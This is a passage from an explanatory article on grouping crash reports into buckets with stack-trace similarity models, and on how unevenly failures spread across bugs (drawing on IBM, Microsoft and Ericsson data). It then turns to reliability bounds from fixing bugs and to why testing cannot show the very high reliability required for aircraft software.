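All of these methods treat two functions as either identical or different, even when a programmer would see that they are related, as with get() and getAll(). *S3M* (Khvorov, Muller Rodrigues and colleagues, 2021) was the first to use deep learning to compare stack traces. Its neural network reads a trace in both directions and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar traces. A second network compares two embeddings and produces a score.

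Khvorov and colleagues tested S3M by giving it new reports and having it rank the existing buckets. It ranked the right bucket first for 77% of JetBrains reports, compared with 72% for TraceSim. For reports about NetBeans, another programming tool, the figures were 53% for S3M and 42% for TraceSim. The researchers attribute the gap between the two datasets to bucket size. A JetBrains bucket held 35.5 traces on average and a NetBeans bucket only 1.3, so a new NetBeans report usually had just one earlier example to match.

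S3M had a fixed vocabulary, which is a problem because programmers constantly add new functions. In *Stack Trace Deduplication*, Shibaev, Sushentsev and colleagues (2024) split names into fragments, so that a new name is made up of familiar parts. Their system uses embeddings to quickly find the ten most similar earlier traces. A slower model then compares each of them with the new trace, giving extra weight to frames that appear in both. If even the best match scores below a set limit, the report starts a new bucket.

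Al Mamun and colleagues instead started with a language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on pairs of stack traces, moving the embeddings of duplicates closer together and those of non-duplicates further apart. Their method, dedupT, uses only the top ten or so frames, because an earlier study found that when the function that needs fixing appears in the trace, it is among those frames about 90% of the time.

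Both teams used four public collections of reports, about Ubuntu, Eclipse, NetBeans and Gnome. Shibaev and colleagues added SlowOps, a collection of 886,730 reports from JetBrains about programs that responded too slowly. The table shows how often each method ranked the right bucket first.

| Dataset | S3M (2024 test) | Shibaev's model (2024 test) | S3M (2025 test) | TraceSim (2025 test) | dedupT (2025 test) |
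|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 32% | 65% | 61% | 69% | 74% |
| Eclipse | 52% | 75% | 64% | 69% | 72% |
| NetBeans | 25% | 52% | 53% | 62% | 68% |
| Gnome | 25% | 45% | 50% | 64% | 68% |
| SlowOps | 95% | 98% | – | – | – |

The new methods score best in their own tests, but S3M's scores differ greatly between the two tests. Shibaev and colleagues left out every new report that was identical to an earlier one, since JetBrains groups those without a similarity model, and this made the test harder. TraceSim scored lower than S3M in 2021 but higher in 2025. The later version of TraceSim can use all the stack traces in a report, while S3M uses only one, and 61% of NetBeans reports contain several.

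On SlowOps, every method Shibaev and colleagues tried scored at least 93%, including one that mostly counts shared frames. SlowOps buckets hold 652 reports on average, while almost nine out of ten buckets in Eclipse, NetBeans and Gnome hold only one. If this pattern is general, sophisticated methods matter most for rare bugs, and simple ones are enough for a company that only wants to find its most common crashes. But SlowOps covers only one kind of problem, so it is weak evidence for this.

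Al Mamun and colleagues also tested whether a better ranking saves work. One of them reviewed 100 Eclipse reports with suggestions from both dedupT and TraceSim, without knowing which tool had produced which. The annotator confirmed the correct bucket for 89 reports with dedupT and 77 with TraceSim, and took 120 minutes with dedupT and 172 with TraceSim. In another test, they used OpenAI's embeddings to find 20 candidate buckets and had GPT-4o rank them. It put the right bucket first only about 42% of the time, partly because the right bucket was sometimes not among the 20. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

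### Language models without special training

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) had more success with an off-the-shelf model from OpenAI. It worked with crashes from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of altered or random inputs. For each crash, GPTrace obtains embeddings of the full stack trace, a shortened trace and a report from a tool that detects memory errors. It adds the three embeddings together and looks for dense clusters among the sums. The method doesn't need examples of duplicate crashes to learn from.

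The test covered about 327,000 crashes from 50 known bugs in 14 programs. GPTrace's average F-measure was 94 out of 100, against 76 for Crashwalk, a tool that hashes stack traces. Both tools very rarely grouped crashes from different bugs together, but Crashwalk did badly at keeping crashes from the same bug together. In one program with a single bug, Crashwalk created 121 groups and GPTrace created one.

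The hardest program was xmllint, which checks XML files. It had eight bugs, for which Crashwalk created 825 groups and GPTrace created 22. GPTrace's F-measure was 68, while a rival method that put every crash into one group scored 75, because one bug had caused 79% of the crashes. That single group would have been useless to a programmer looking for the other seven bugs, so a high F-measure does not guarantee useful groups when failures are this skewed.

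Herter and colleagues did not compare GPTrace with TraceSim or S3M, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over hashing requires a language model. They also acknowledge that the model's training data probably included information about these well-known programs, and that GPTrace might do worse on unfamiliar software.

### What counts as the right answer

To score a method, researchers need to know which crashes share a bug. In most of these tests, they treat developers' past decisions as the correct answers. Vasiliev and colleagues, for example, used a year of logs from JetBrains' crash reporting system. They counted two reports as duplicates if a developer had compared and grouped them, and as different if the developer had compared them and left them apart.

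Developers' records of duplicate crashes have gaps. Bartz and colleagues note that a developer may close several similar crashes as impossible to reproduce without marking them as duplicates, so a method that correctly matches them could score lower. Shibaev and colleagues found identical stack traces in different buckets of the public collections, perhaps because developers had separated them by operating system or version. A method that looks only at the trace cannot tell these crashes apart.

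A probably more serious problem is that developers often decide which crashes share a bug by looking at stack traces, the same evidence the software uses. For SlowOps, JetBrains' developers created a category for each distinctive combination of frames, and the methods under test then compared frames. A high score shows that the software groups traces much as a developer would. If one bug crashes a program in two places that look unrelated, and nobody has noticed the connection, the benchmark will count two buckets as the correct answer.

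The fuzzing benchmark avoids some of this because it links every crash to a catalogued bug. Even so, researchers cut its original list from 61 bugs to 54 after discovering that some entries had the same cause. Herter and colleagues could not reproduce the crashes for another four.

The best evidence that two buckets share a bug is that one fix stops the reports in both. WER can provide this evidence because Microsoft tracks the number of reports after each update, but only after someone has found and fixed the bug.

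## How unevenly are failures spread across bugs?

Evidence that a few bugs cause most failures is older than automated crash reporting. Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known early figures in 1984. He traced the causes of failures that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980 in nine of IBM's most widely used products.

### Nine IBM products

Adams grouped the bugs by failure rate, meaning how long a typical customer would use the product, on average, before a given bug caused a failure. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, give the averages for the nine products:

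| One failure every | Share of bugs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

If 5,000 customers each used one of these products for a year, a bug from the top row would cause about one failure among them, while a bug from the bottom row would cause more than 3,000.

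People who cite Adams usually repeat two figures, both correct: a third of bugs each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use, and about 2% of bugs cause most failures. The first figure is in the top row of the table. The second comes from the bottom rows. The last two contain 1.4% of the bugs and account for 53.7% of the failures, and adding enough bugs from the row above to reach 2% brings the share of failures to about 58%.

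Adams estimated the times between failures, including the 5,000-year figure, from a few years of use by many customers, treating the failures from each bug as random events with a steady average rate. The last column is also calculated, since dividing each group's share of bugs by its time between failures and scaling the results to add up to 100% reproduces it exactly. The share of failures therefore depends heavily on the very small number of bugs in the bottom row.

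Failures are spread very unevenly across bugs in all nine products, but the percentages for a single product can be well off the average. Cobb and Mills found it remarkable that nine such different products had such similar distributions. The products do have similar shares of rare bugs (31% to 34% in the top row), but the bottom row ranges from 0.0% of bugs in one product to 1.1% in another. Repeating the division for each product shows that the two most failure-prone groups cause roughly a fifth of the failures in one product and more than two-thirds in another. Half of all failures come from about 1% of the bugs in some products and about 3% in the least skewed one.

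Ladkin (2005) drew a shakier conclusion from the same data in *Taking Software Seriously*. Ladkin argued that even the best statistical testing finds only bugs that cause a failure at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Since a third of the reports Adams studied concerned far rarer bugs, Ladkin concluded that testing can find the bugs behind at most two-thirds of failures. But that third of the bugs causes only 0.8% of failures. The conclusion is still correct, but only by luck, because most of the other bugs are also too rare for testing to find. Only the bugs in the bottom two rows of the table cause failures at least once every 11 years, and they account for 53.7% of failures.

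*Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) claims that about 0.3% of the bugs in nine large IBM products, presumably the same nine, caused about 90% of the downtime. Adams's table can't confirm this, because it counts failures but doesn't show how long each one stopped the machine. The claim could be true, but no group of 0.3% of the bugs causes more than 30% of the failures in the table, so failures from the bugs behind most of the downtime would have to last, on average, more than 20 times as long as the others.

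An experiment can avoid some of the problems with customers' reports. *Software reliability* describes one in which researchers ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate how often each bug caused a failure. The rates varied widely. As the researchers corrected the bugs, the logarithm of the overall failure rate fell in nearly a straight line, so each correction removed about the same proportion of the remaining failures. If that proportion were 40%, the first bug would account for 40% of the original failures, the second for 24% and the third for about 14%.

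### Ballmer's memo

On October 2, 2002, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, sent customers a memo about the company's new error reports. He wrote that about 20% of bugs cause 80% of all errors, and that 1% cause half of them, which he called "stunning" (Ballmer, 2002, *Full Text of 10/02 Ballmer Memo*).

The memo doesn't describe the method behind its figures or state which products, what period or how many reports they cover. It also doesn't specify whether a "bug" was something a programmer had diagnosed or just a bucket. Buckets seem more likely, since Microsoft could count them automatically.

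The economist Vilfredo Pareto observed that 20% of Italy's population owned 80% of the land, and people have since found similar ratios elsewhere. Such ratios often come from a power law. For bugs, this would mean that the number with at least x failures is proportional to x^(−a), where a is a constant. If a is greater than 1, the fraction p of bugs with the most failures causes a fraction p^k of all failures, where k = 1 − 1/a.

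If 20% of the bugs cause 80% of the failures, k is about 0.14. With that k, the top 1% of bugs cause about 53% of the failures. So if bugs follow a power law, the figure that stunned Ballmer is roughly what the 80/20 rule implies.

Adams's data are similar for the worst bugs but more skewed overall. On average, the top 1% of IBM's bugs caused about 44% of the failures, and the top 20% caused about 93%.

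Bugs and failures are easy to confuse in figures like these. Ballmer wrote that error reporting had enabled Microsoft to address 29% of *errors* in an update to Windows XP. A news report, CRN's *Microsoft's CEO*, reported this as 20% of all Windows XP *bugs*. By Ballmer's ratio, fewer than 1% of the bugs could have caused that 29% of errors.

### Four Office programs

In 2009, Glerum and colleagues published more precise figures for the early version of Office 2010. They ranked each program's buckets from largest to smallest and divided the reports into four equal parts. The table shows what share of the buckets each quarter of the reports filled. The last column combines the first two quarters.

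| Program | First quarter of reports | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Half of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | 0.227% | 1.690% | 9.80% | 88.4% | 1.9% |
| Outlook | 0.058% | 0.519% | 6.31% | 93.1% | 0.6% |
| PowerPoint | 0.106% | 0.493% | 7.99% | 91.4% | 0.6% |
| Word | 0.057% | 0.268% | 7.95% | 91.7% | 0.3% |

If Word had 10,000 buckets, the largest six would hold a quarter of all reports and the next 27 would hold another quarter. About 9,170 small buckets would hold the last quarter.

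Ballmer's claim that 1% of bugs cause half of errors falls inside this range. Half of Excel's reports are in almost 2% of its buckets, while for each of the other three programs, half are in less than 1%. His 80/20 figure is harder to check, because the table has no entry between 75% and 100% of reports. In Excel, the first 75% of reports fill about 12% of the buckets. The next 5% are a fifth of the remaining reports, and since the larger buckets come first, they fill at most a fifth of the remaining buckets. So 80% of Excel's reports are in between 12% and 29% of its buckets. For Word, the range is 8% to 27%, so Ballmer's 20% is possible for both programs.

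The Office figures support the memo only so far, because both came from Microsoft and relied on the same reporting system.

### Buckets that are not bugs

Adams traced failures to bugs, whereas Glerum and colleagues counted buckets. WER often splits one bug across several buckets, which can make the skew look more extreme than it is.

Imagine a program with ten bugs. One causes 910 crashes and the other nine cause ten each, so 10% of the bugs cause 91% of the crashes. Now suppose the crash-reporting software puts 90 of the first bug's reports into a separate bucket each. There are now 100 buckets, and the largest holds 820 of the 1,000 reports. Somebody who counted each bucket as a bug would conclude that 1% of the bugs cause 82% of the crashes.

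The Office data show how large this effect could be. In Outlook, one-hit buckets held 10% of all reports, or ten of every 100. All ten fall in the last quarter of the table, which also includes 15 other reports. Those 15 shared buckets, so they filled at most seven or eight. One-hit buckets therefore made up more than half of the buckets in the last quarter, and at least 53% of all Outlook buckets.

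If every one-hit bucket was a grouping mistake, as Glerum and colleagues assumed, more than half of Outlook's buckets were not separate bugs. Without them, the buckets that hold half of all reports would make up at least 1.2% of those remaining, instead of 0.6%, and at most about 5%, because the buckets are ranked by size. The tail would be much shorter, but a few bugs would still cause most of the crashes.

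Splitting a bug's reports across several buckets can also hide part of the skew. Almost 31% of PowerPoint's reports were in a bucket other than the main one for their bug. The bucket counts therefore exaggerate the number of small bugs and may understate the size of the large ones, which probably have the most misplaced reports.

### Nine thousand unusual users

The Office figures come from 9,000 people at Microsoft, who probably didn't use Word the way people at a law firm or a school do.

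When Glerum and colleagues took these figures, programmers had already fixed the bugs behind more than 22% of the reports. If those bugs had mostly stopped producing new reports, the distribution was flatter than at the start. But this was an early version that customers had not yet seen, so it may have contained a few very common bugs that Microsoft would remove before release. The two effects work in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

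A group this small also misses most rare bugs, such as those that affect one person in a million. The tail for a released product should therefore contain many bugs that the Office test never found.

Figures for Windows Vista, which ordinary customers used, suggest that the skew was not limited to Microsoft's staff. The 500 largest buckets held 65% of all Vista reports, and 58% after a major update that included fixes. Glerum and colleagues don't give the total number of Vista buckets, so we can't calculate what percentage of bugs those 500 represent. But if there were at least 50,000 buckets, the 500 were at most 1% of them, and Vista was more skewed than Ballmer's rule.

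### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Glerum and colleagues write that error reports "follow a Pareto distribution". People often use this phrase loosely to mean that a few causes produce most of the effects. Strictly, it means a power law, which is a much stronger claim.

People often look for a power law by plotting the data on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. If y = x^(−a), then log y = −a log x, so the points form a straight line. But other skewed distributions can also look almost straight over part of their range, especially when there are only a few points at the top.

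Under a power law, one value of k should fit every quartile in the table. For Excel, the largest 0.227% of buckets hold 25% of reports, which gives a k of about 0.23. With that k, 75% of reports should be in 28% of buckets, but they are in 12%. For Word, the same calculation gives 21%, but the actual figure is 8%. Neither program's reports fit a single power law, although splitting may have distorted the counts.

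A better test is to fit a power law to the data, generate many artificial datasets from it, and see whether the real data differ from them more than chance would explain. *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?* (Walkinshaw and Minku, 2018) applied this test to 100 open-source projects, using the number of bug fixes that affected each file. The test ruled out a power law in about a third of the projects. For the rest, it showed only that the data were compatible with one.

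The exact shape of the distribution matters little to a programmer deciding which bug to fix first, as long as it is strongly skewed. It matters more for estimating how many rare bugs are left, because extending a straight line into the part of the graph with no data could give an answer that is wrong by a large factor.

### A few modules contain most of the bugs

Walkinshaw and Minku studied whether a few parts of a program contain most of its bugs. People often confuse this with the question Ballmer and Adams were interested in, which is whether a few bugs cause most of a program's failures. Both claims use the numbers 20 and 80, but either could be true without the other. A program could have 80% of its bugs in 20% of its files even if every bug caused exactly one failure.

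The best-known study of the first claim is Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*. It examined two releases of a telephone switching system, divided into modules, which are separate parts of a program. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, repeated the analysis on three telecommunications projects. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, did so again on five releases of a system for mobile networks, and compared all three sets of results:

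| Study | Share of bugs found before release that were in the worst 20% of modules | Share of bugs found after release that were in the worst 10% of modules |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 60% | 80–100% |
| Andersson and Runeson | 63–70% | 59–74% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 63–80% | 39–62% |

The studies agree quite well on bugs found before release. The worst 20% of modules contained only 23% to 39% of the code, so size alone does not explain why they had more bugs.

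The figures for bugs found after release vary more, perhaps because the studies measured different things. All three counted bugs found in tests at the customer's site. Fenton and Ohlsson also counted bugs from the first year of normal use, and Andersson and Runeson counted those from the first few months, but Galinac Grbac and colleagues had no data from normal use. Judging by these figures, the bugs customers run into may be concentrated in even fewer modules, but three studies are too few to be sure.

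All three datasets also came from one company, Ericsson. Walkinshaw and Minku wanted a broader sample, so they searched the histories of 100 projects in 11 programming languages for changes whose descriptions included the words "bug" and "fix". On average, the most frequently fixed 20% of files accounted for about 80% of the fixes, as the rule predicts.

But most fixes changed several files, and this way of counting treats one bug fixed in four files as four bugs. Walkinshaw and Minku found that fewer than half of the other files involved in those fixes were in the top 20%. In the median project, 32% of the files were involved in 80% of the fixes.

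Walkinshaw and Minku suspect that many of the most frequently fixed files aren't especially buggy. A file that many others depend on may need adjusting whenever somebody fixes a bug elsewhere. They had not tested this, but if it is right, a file's fix count partly reflects how many other files depend on it.

### Lunch and dinner

A module with many bugs before release may have either many or few afterwards. Fenton and Neil (2000), in *Software Metrics*, compare predicting the later number from the earlier one to seeing someone eat a very large lunch and predicting the size of their dinner. The person may be a big eater who will also have a large dinner, or may be too full to want any.

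In one of the two releases Fenton and Ohlsson studied, 93% of the bugs found before release were in modules where nobody found any afterwards. In the other, 77% were. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers had worked hardest on those modules, so they found many bugs, which the programmers then fixed. A module with no known bugs may be very good or poorly tested.

How much customers use a module matters as well. If nobody ever runs it, it will never fail, however many bugs it contains.

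The replications suggest that modules with many bugs before release often keep having them afterwards. Where the original study had 93% and 77%, Andersson and Runeson's projects had between 13% and 36%, and those of Galinac Grbac and colleagues had between 2% and 26%. Andersson and Runeson argued that some modules are so central to a system that they cause trouble throughout its life. Galinac Grbac and colleagues also found that modules with more bugs before release tended to have more afterwards, with correlations ranging from a weak 0.27 to a strong 0.88. Their "after release" bugs all came from one last round of tests, so their results are a better guide to what testers will find next than to what customers will find.

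Differences in testing could explain much of the disagreement. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite another project in which 38% of the modules, all of which had seemed sound in testing, contained 94% of the bugs found in the field. The pattern did not recur in the same developers' next project, and the researchers who studied both projects attributed this to differences in how much review and testing each had received. None of the three Ericsson studies had data on testing effort, so their researchers couldn't check this explanation.

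Even if we could predict perfectly where the remaining bugs are, we would not know which modules will fail most often. When several failures came from the same bug, Galinac Grbac and colleagues deleted the duplicate reports so that each bug counted once. This is the right way to count bugs, but it discards the number of failures each bug caused, which is the information a crash reporting system collects.

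At Adams's failure rates, a module with fewer bugs can fail far more often than one with more. Suppose one module still has five bugs after release, each of which causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use, and another has a single bug that causes a failure every 1.58 years. If 1,000 customers use the program for a year, the first module will fail about once and the second more than 600 times.

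## What does fixing the most frequent bugs first achieve, and where does it stop?

A ranking by crash count shows programmers where to start, but not how much the program will improve after 20 fixes or 500. A simple model can give a rough estimate, and it also shows why the improvement slows down.

### Fixing each bug when it first appears

Suppose a program has N bugs, and each causes failures at random at its own average rate, λ, per hour of use. Hours add up across users, so 1,000 people who each use the program for an hour contribute 1,000 hours.

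A bug that causes an average of λ failures per hour has a chance of e^(−λt) of causing none in t hours. For example, a bug that causes a failure every 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of causing none in the first 1,000 hours and a 0.7% chance in the first 5,000.

Now suppose the program's maker correctly fixes each bug as soon as it causes its first failure. After t hours, a bug still has its full failure rate if nobody has run into it, and otherwise it is gone. On average, it contributes λe^(−λt) to the program's failure rate. Adding this up for all the bugs gives the failure rate we should expect of the whole program:

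Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢt)

The maker in this model doesn't rank anything. Frequent bugs tend to disappear first simply because they turn up first.

Unfortunately, nobody knows the failure rate of a bug that nobody has found. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, get around this by working out how large the sum could possibly be. A very frequent bug will almost certainly be gone after t hours. A very rare one will probably still be there, but it hardly matters. The most troublesome bugs are somewhere in between, as this table for one million hours of use shows:

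| Bug causes one failure every | Chance that it remains | Expected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 0.37 |
| 10 million hours | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100 million hours | 99% | 0.01 |

To find the worst rate exactly, we differentiate λe^(−λt) with respect to λ, which gives (1 − λt)e^(−λt). This is zero when λ = 1/t, so the worst bug causes, on average, one failure in the time people have used the program so far. Substituting 1/t for λ gives a contribution of 1/(et). No bug can contribute more than that on average, so N bugs together contribute at most N/(et).

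If a program starts with 1,000 bugs and people use it for a million hours, the expected failure rate is at most 1,000 ÷ (2.718 × 1,000,000), or about one failure every 2,700 hours. This is true even if the program originally crashed every few minutes.

The bound is an average, so a particular program could do worse. With one bug, chance matters a great deal, since the bug either remains or doesn't. With 1,000 bugs that all have the worst possible rate, about 368 would remain after a million hours, and the actual number would rarely differ from that by more than 30.

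### The assumptions behind the bound

The bound depends on the same three conditions as crash reporting. Frequency affects it through t, the total hours of use. If ten people use the program for 100 hours each, t is 1,000, and the bound for 1,000 bugs is one failure every 2.7 hours, which is too high to be reassuring.

Failures must also trigger reports. If a bug makes a spreadsheet show a wrong total and nobody notices, the bug will keep causing wrong totals just as often, however long people use the program.

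Attribution is the most demanding condition, because the model assumes that programmers find the cause after one failure and immediately fix it for everyone. If only one failure in d leads to a fix, on average, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound becomes Nd/(et). If d is 100, the program with 1,000 bugs could still fail every 27 hours after a million hours of use.

Two more assumptions are that people keep using the program in the same way and that fixes don't introduce new bugs. A new habit can turn a rare bug into a common one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure that results from it.

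### Early gains and a stubborn tail

Consider a program with 1,000 bugs. Ten of them each cause a failure every 1,000 hours, 90 every 100,000 hours and 900 every 10 million hours. At first the ten frequent bugs cause 91% of the failures and the 900 rare ones less than 1%. If the maker fixes each bug after its first failure, the program improves like this:

| Total hours of use | Bugs fixed | Average hours between failures | Worst case according to the bound |
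|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91 | – |
| 1,000 | 7 | 215 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 1,100 | 27 |
| 100,000 | 76 | 2,400 | 270 |
| 1 million | 186 | 12,300 | 2,700 |
| 10 million | 669 | 30,200 | 27,000 |

The first 19 fixes eliminate 92% of failures. Between one million and ten million hours of use, the maker fixes another 483 bugs, but the time between failures increases only about two and a half times. Each of the first 19 fixes prevents about 5,000 times as many failures per hour as each of those 483.

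The bound is far too pessimistic early on, because most of the bugs are much rarer than the worst case. It is nearly right by ten million hours, because the 900 rare bugs each cause a failure every ten million hours, which is exactly the worst-case rate at that point.

Littlewood and Strigini give an example from the testing of a military-style command and control system, whose programmers tried to fix the cause of each failure. After 40 failures, the average time to the next failure was estimated with a statistical model at 289 units of running time. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054. Reliability had improved less than fourfold for an almost twelvefold increase in total running time. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini write that they have consistently seen the same diminishing returns in their own work.

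The failure rates of real bugs are spread across a range rather than falling into three groups. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) argue that these rates should roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. A program reaches a line of code only after taking a series of branches, such as "if the document has footnotes" and then "if the footnote refers to a table". The chance of reaching the line is the product of the chances of taking each branch, and products of many varying numbers tend towards a log-normal distribution.

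They checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. The execution rates of its parts were close to log-normally distributed, although the fit was poor at the extremes, and its known bugs caused failures at close to the rates the theory predicted. They also cite earlier research in which a log-normal curve fitted Adams's IBM data better than his power law.

If failure rates are log-normal, the bound becomes N/(√(2π)σt), where σ measures how widely the logarithms of the rates are spread. For the IBM and Stratus operating systems in their comparison, σ ranged from about 2.6 to 3.5. With σ = 3, the program with 1,000 bugs would fail at most once every 7,500 hours after a million hours of use, instead of once every 2,700. A wider spread lowers the bound because fewer bugs have rates close to the worst one.

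### Vista before and after

In the model, failures become more evenly spread across bugs as the maker fixes the frequent ones. Something similar happened with Windows Vista. The share of reports in the 500 largest buckets fell from 65% to 58% with Service Pack 1, the first major update. Glerum and colleagues attribute this to programmers fixing the bugs that users ran into most often.

We can estimate how much of an improvement this might be. Suppose users of the original version sent 1,000 reports, 650 in the top 500 buckets and 350 in the rest. If the update added no new bugs and people used Windows as before, the buckets outside the top 500 would then hold at most 350 reports. Those reports are now 42% of the total, so the total would be at most 833, a drop of at least a sixth.

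But the percentages are weak evidence that the number of reports fell, because the distribution would also have flattened if the update had fixed nothing and added thousands of rare bugs.

The change was also much smaller than in the example with 1,000 bugs, where the ten most frequent remaining bugs' share of failures falls from 91% to 11% after 10,000 hours. Vista's programmers could not fix everything at once, and when they fixed a large bucket, another nearly as large probably took its place.

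### When a fix is not worth installing

In 1984, Adams used the IBM data to examine whether customers should install fixes for bugs they had not yet encountered or wait until a bug caused them trouble. He found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of frequent bugs, which IBM found early in a product's life. Once a product had seen hundreds of months of use, the typical customer was better off waiting in most cases.

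Installing a fix takes effort, and the fix may contain a mistake. Suppose a bug causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use, as a third of the bugs in Adams's data did. Installing the fix prevents 0.0002 failures a year for a customer. If one such fix in 1,000 introduces a bug that causes a failure every year, installing a fix causes 0.001 failures a year on average, five times as many as it prevents.

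Software companies now install most updates automatically, so the effort of installing a fix matters less than it did in 1984. A fix can still cause new failures, and having more users doesn't change how that risk compares with the benefit. If 100 million people each use the program for a year, the rare bug causes 20,000 failures. If the fix has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a failure for each user that year, it causes an expected 100,000 failures.

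Adams's argument is about failures that happen by chance, so it does not apply to security flaws, which an attacker can trigger on purpose.

### Why a long record without failures proves so little

One crash every few thousand hours may be good enough for a word processor, but the usual target for a single function of an airliner's electronics is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

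Littlewood and Strigini asked how much we can conclude from a period of use without any failures. They assumed that we know nothing about the software beforehand and that it fails at a constant, unknown rate. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and of another 9,000, one in ten. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without a failure, the software would first have to run for a billion hours without one.

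Bishop and Bloomfield's bound gives a similar answer. Even if we knew a program had started with just one bug, it would take up to 368 million hours of use to bring the expected failure rate below one per billion hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take for a system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure. One failure would still give them only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

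Testing software and fixing each bug that appears is not a feasible way to make it reliable enough for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs in which the failure rate fell by a roughly constant proportion with each fix. They assumed that this would continue until the programs reached that reliability. One program would need 23 bugs removed, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

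A widely used program can accumulate a billion hours of use quickly, since a billion Windows computers would do it in one hour. But that experience comes only after release, when any catastrophe would be real, and each update makes the earlier record less relevant. Aircraft accumulate hours far more slowly. The world's jet airliners fly about 50 million hours a year (Bishop, 2013, *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*), so the fleet would need 20 years to reach a billion.

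Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that their basic message was still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the test itself was right. They also complained that others credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could prove. They had never proposed one and thought it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system.

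### Limiting the total number of accidents

Bishop proposed a way to limit the total number of failures even if we can't show that the failure rate is tiny. If programmers fix each bug after its first failure, a program with N bugs can fail at most N times, no matter how many people use it.

A bug may take several attempts to fix. If each failure has a probability p of leading to a successful fix, a bug will cause 1/p failures on average before it is gone. A backup system or the pilot may prevent most of these failures from becoming accidents. If each failure has a probability q of causing an accident, N bugs will cause at most N × q/p accidents on average.

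Bishop's example is an aircraft component with one dangerous bug. Each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a successful fix and a 0.1% chance of causing an accident. We should then expect at most ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the lifetime of the entire fleet. These limits don't depend on the bug's failure rate, so they hold even if engineers badly underestimated it.

This assumes that airlines ground the fleet after every failure until the attempt to fix it is over. If they keep flying and each attempt takes three months, the limit roughly doubles, to 0.021 accidents. Bishop assumes that the manufacturer sells ten units a month for five years, that each is in use 60% of the time, and that the bug causes a failure every 10,000 hours. That gives about 8 million hours of use, in which we would expect about 0.8 accidents if nobody ever fixed the bug. Fixing it therefore prevents more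 than 97% of them. (Bishop's own figure for the hours is twice as high, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, so the accident rate per hour in the paper is too low.)

Early passengers face more than the average risk because they fly with the bug, while later ones face less because investigators have learned from its failures. Bishop acknowledges this and says that regulators and safety standards do not accept the argument. Bishop suggests using the argument as a backup, in case a claim that the software has no dangerous bugs turns out to be wrong.

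The argument also requires that the first accident be one that people can survive and investigate, which is not true of every technology.

### Counting crashes is not the same as measuring harm

Suppose one bug crashes Word 5,000 times and wastes a minute of the user's time each time, while another crashes it 20 times and destroys a week's work each time. Users lose about 83 hours to the first bug and 800 to the second, assuming a 40-hour week. But a ranking by count puts the first bug far ahead, and a bucket label doesn't record what the user lost.

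The top of the list may not contain bugs the company can fix. Microsoft's *Another interesting detail from the analysis of Windows Error Reporting data* (2008) describes a ranking of error reports about Explorer, the program that displays the Windows desktop and folders. Variants of one virus filled the first six places. The first real bug was seventh, with 80 times fewer reports than the entry above it.

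Security flaws are the hardest bugs to rank by frequency, because a bug's failure rate reflects normal use, while an attacker can trigger the bug deliberately. A bug that crashes a program only when somebody opens a file with a very unusual combination of settings may cause one failure in ten million hours. Once an attacker knows about it, they can create such a file and send it to a million people.

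Programmers often can't tell in advance which crashes are dangerous. Microsoft's *Every crash is a potential security vulnerability* (2008) reports that whenever a post described a programming error that could cause a crash, the company's security team got excited and looked for ways to exploit it.

The security company VulnCheck reported in 2026 that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. A company that could identify those in advance could safely leave many others for later. But counting accidental crashes is a poor way to find them, because a careful attacker would prefer a flaw that rarely causes one.

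### One report among a billion

In 2008, a single WER crash report led Microsoft to one of the most dangerous flaws in the history of Windows. John Lambert, who worked on security at Microsoft, told the story on Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking.

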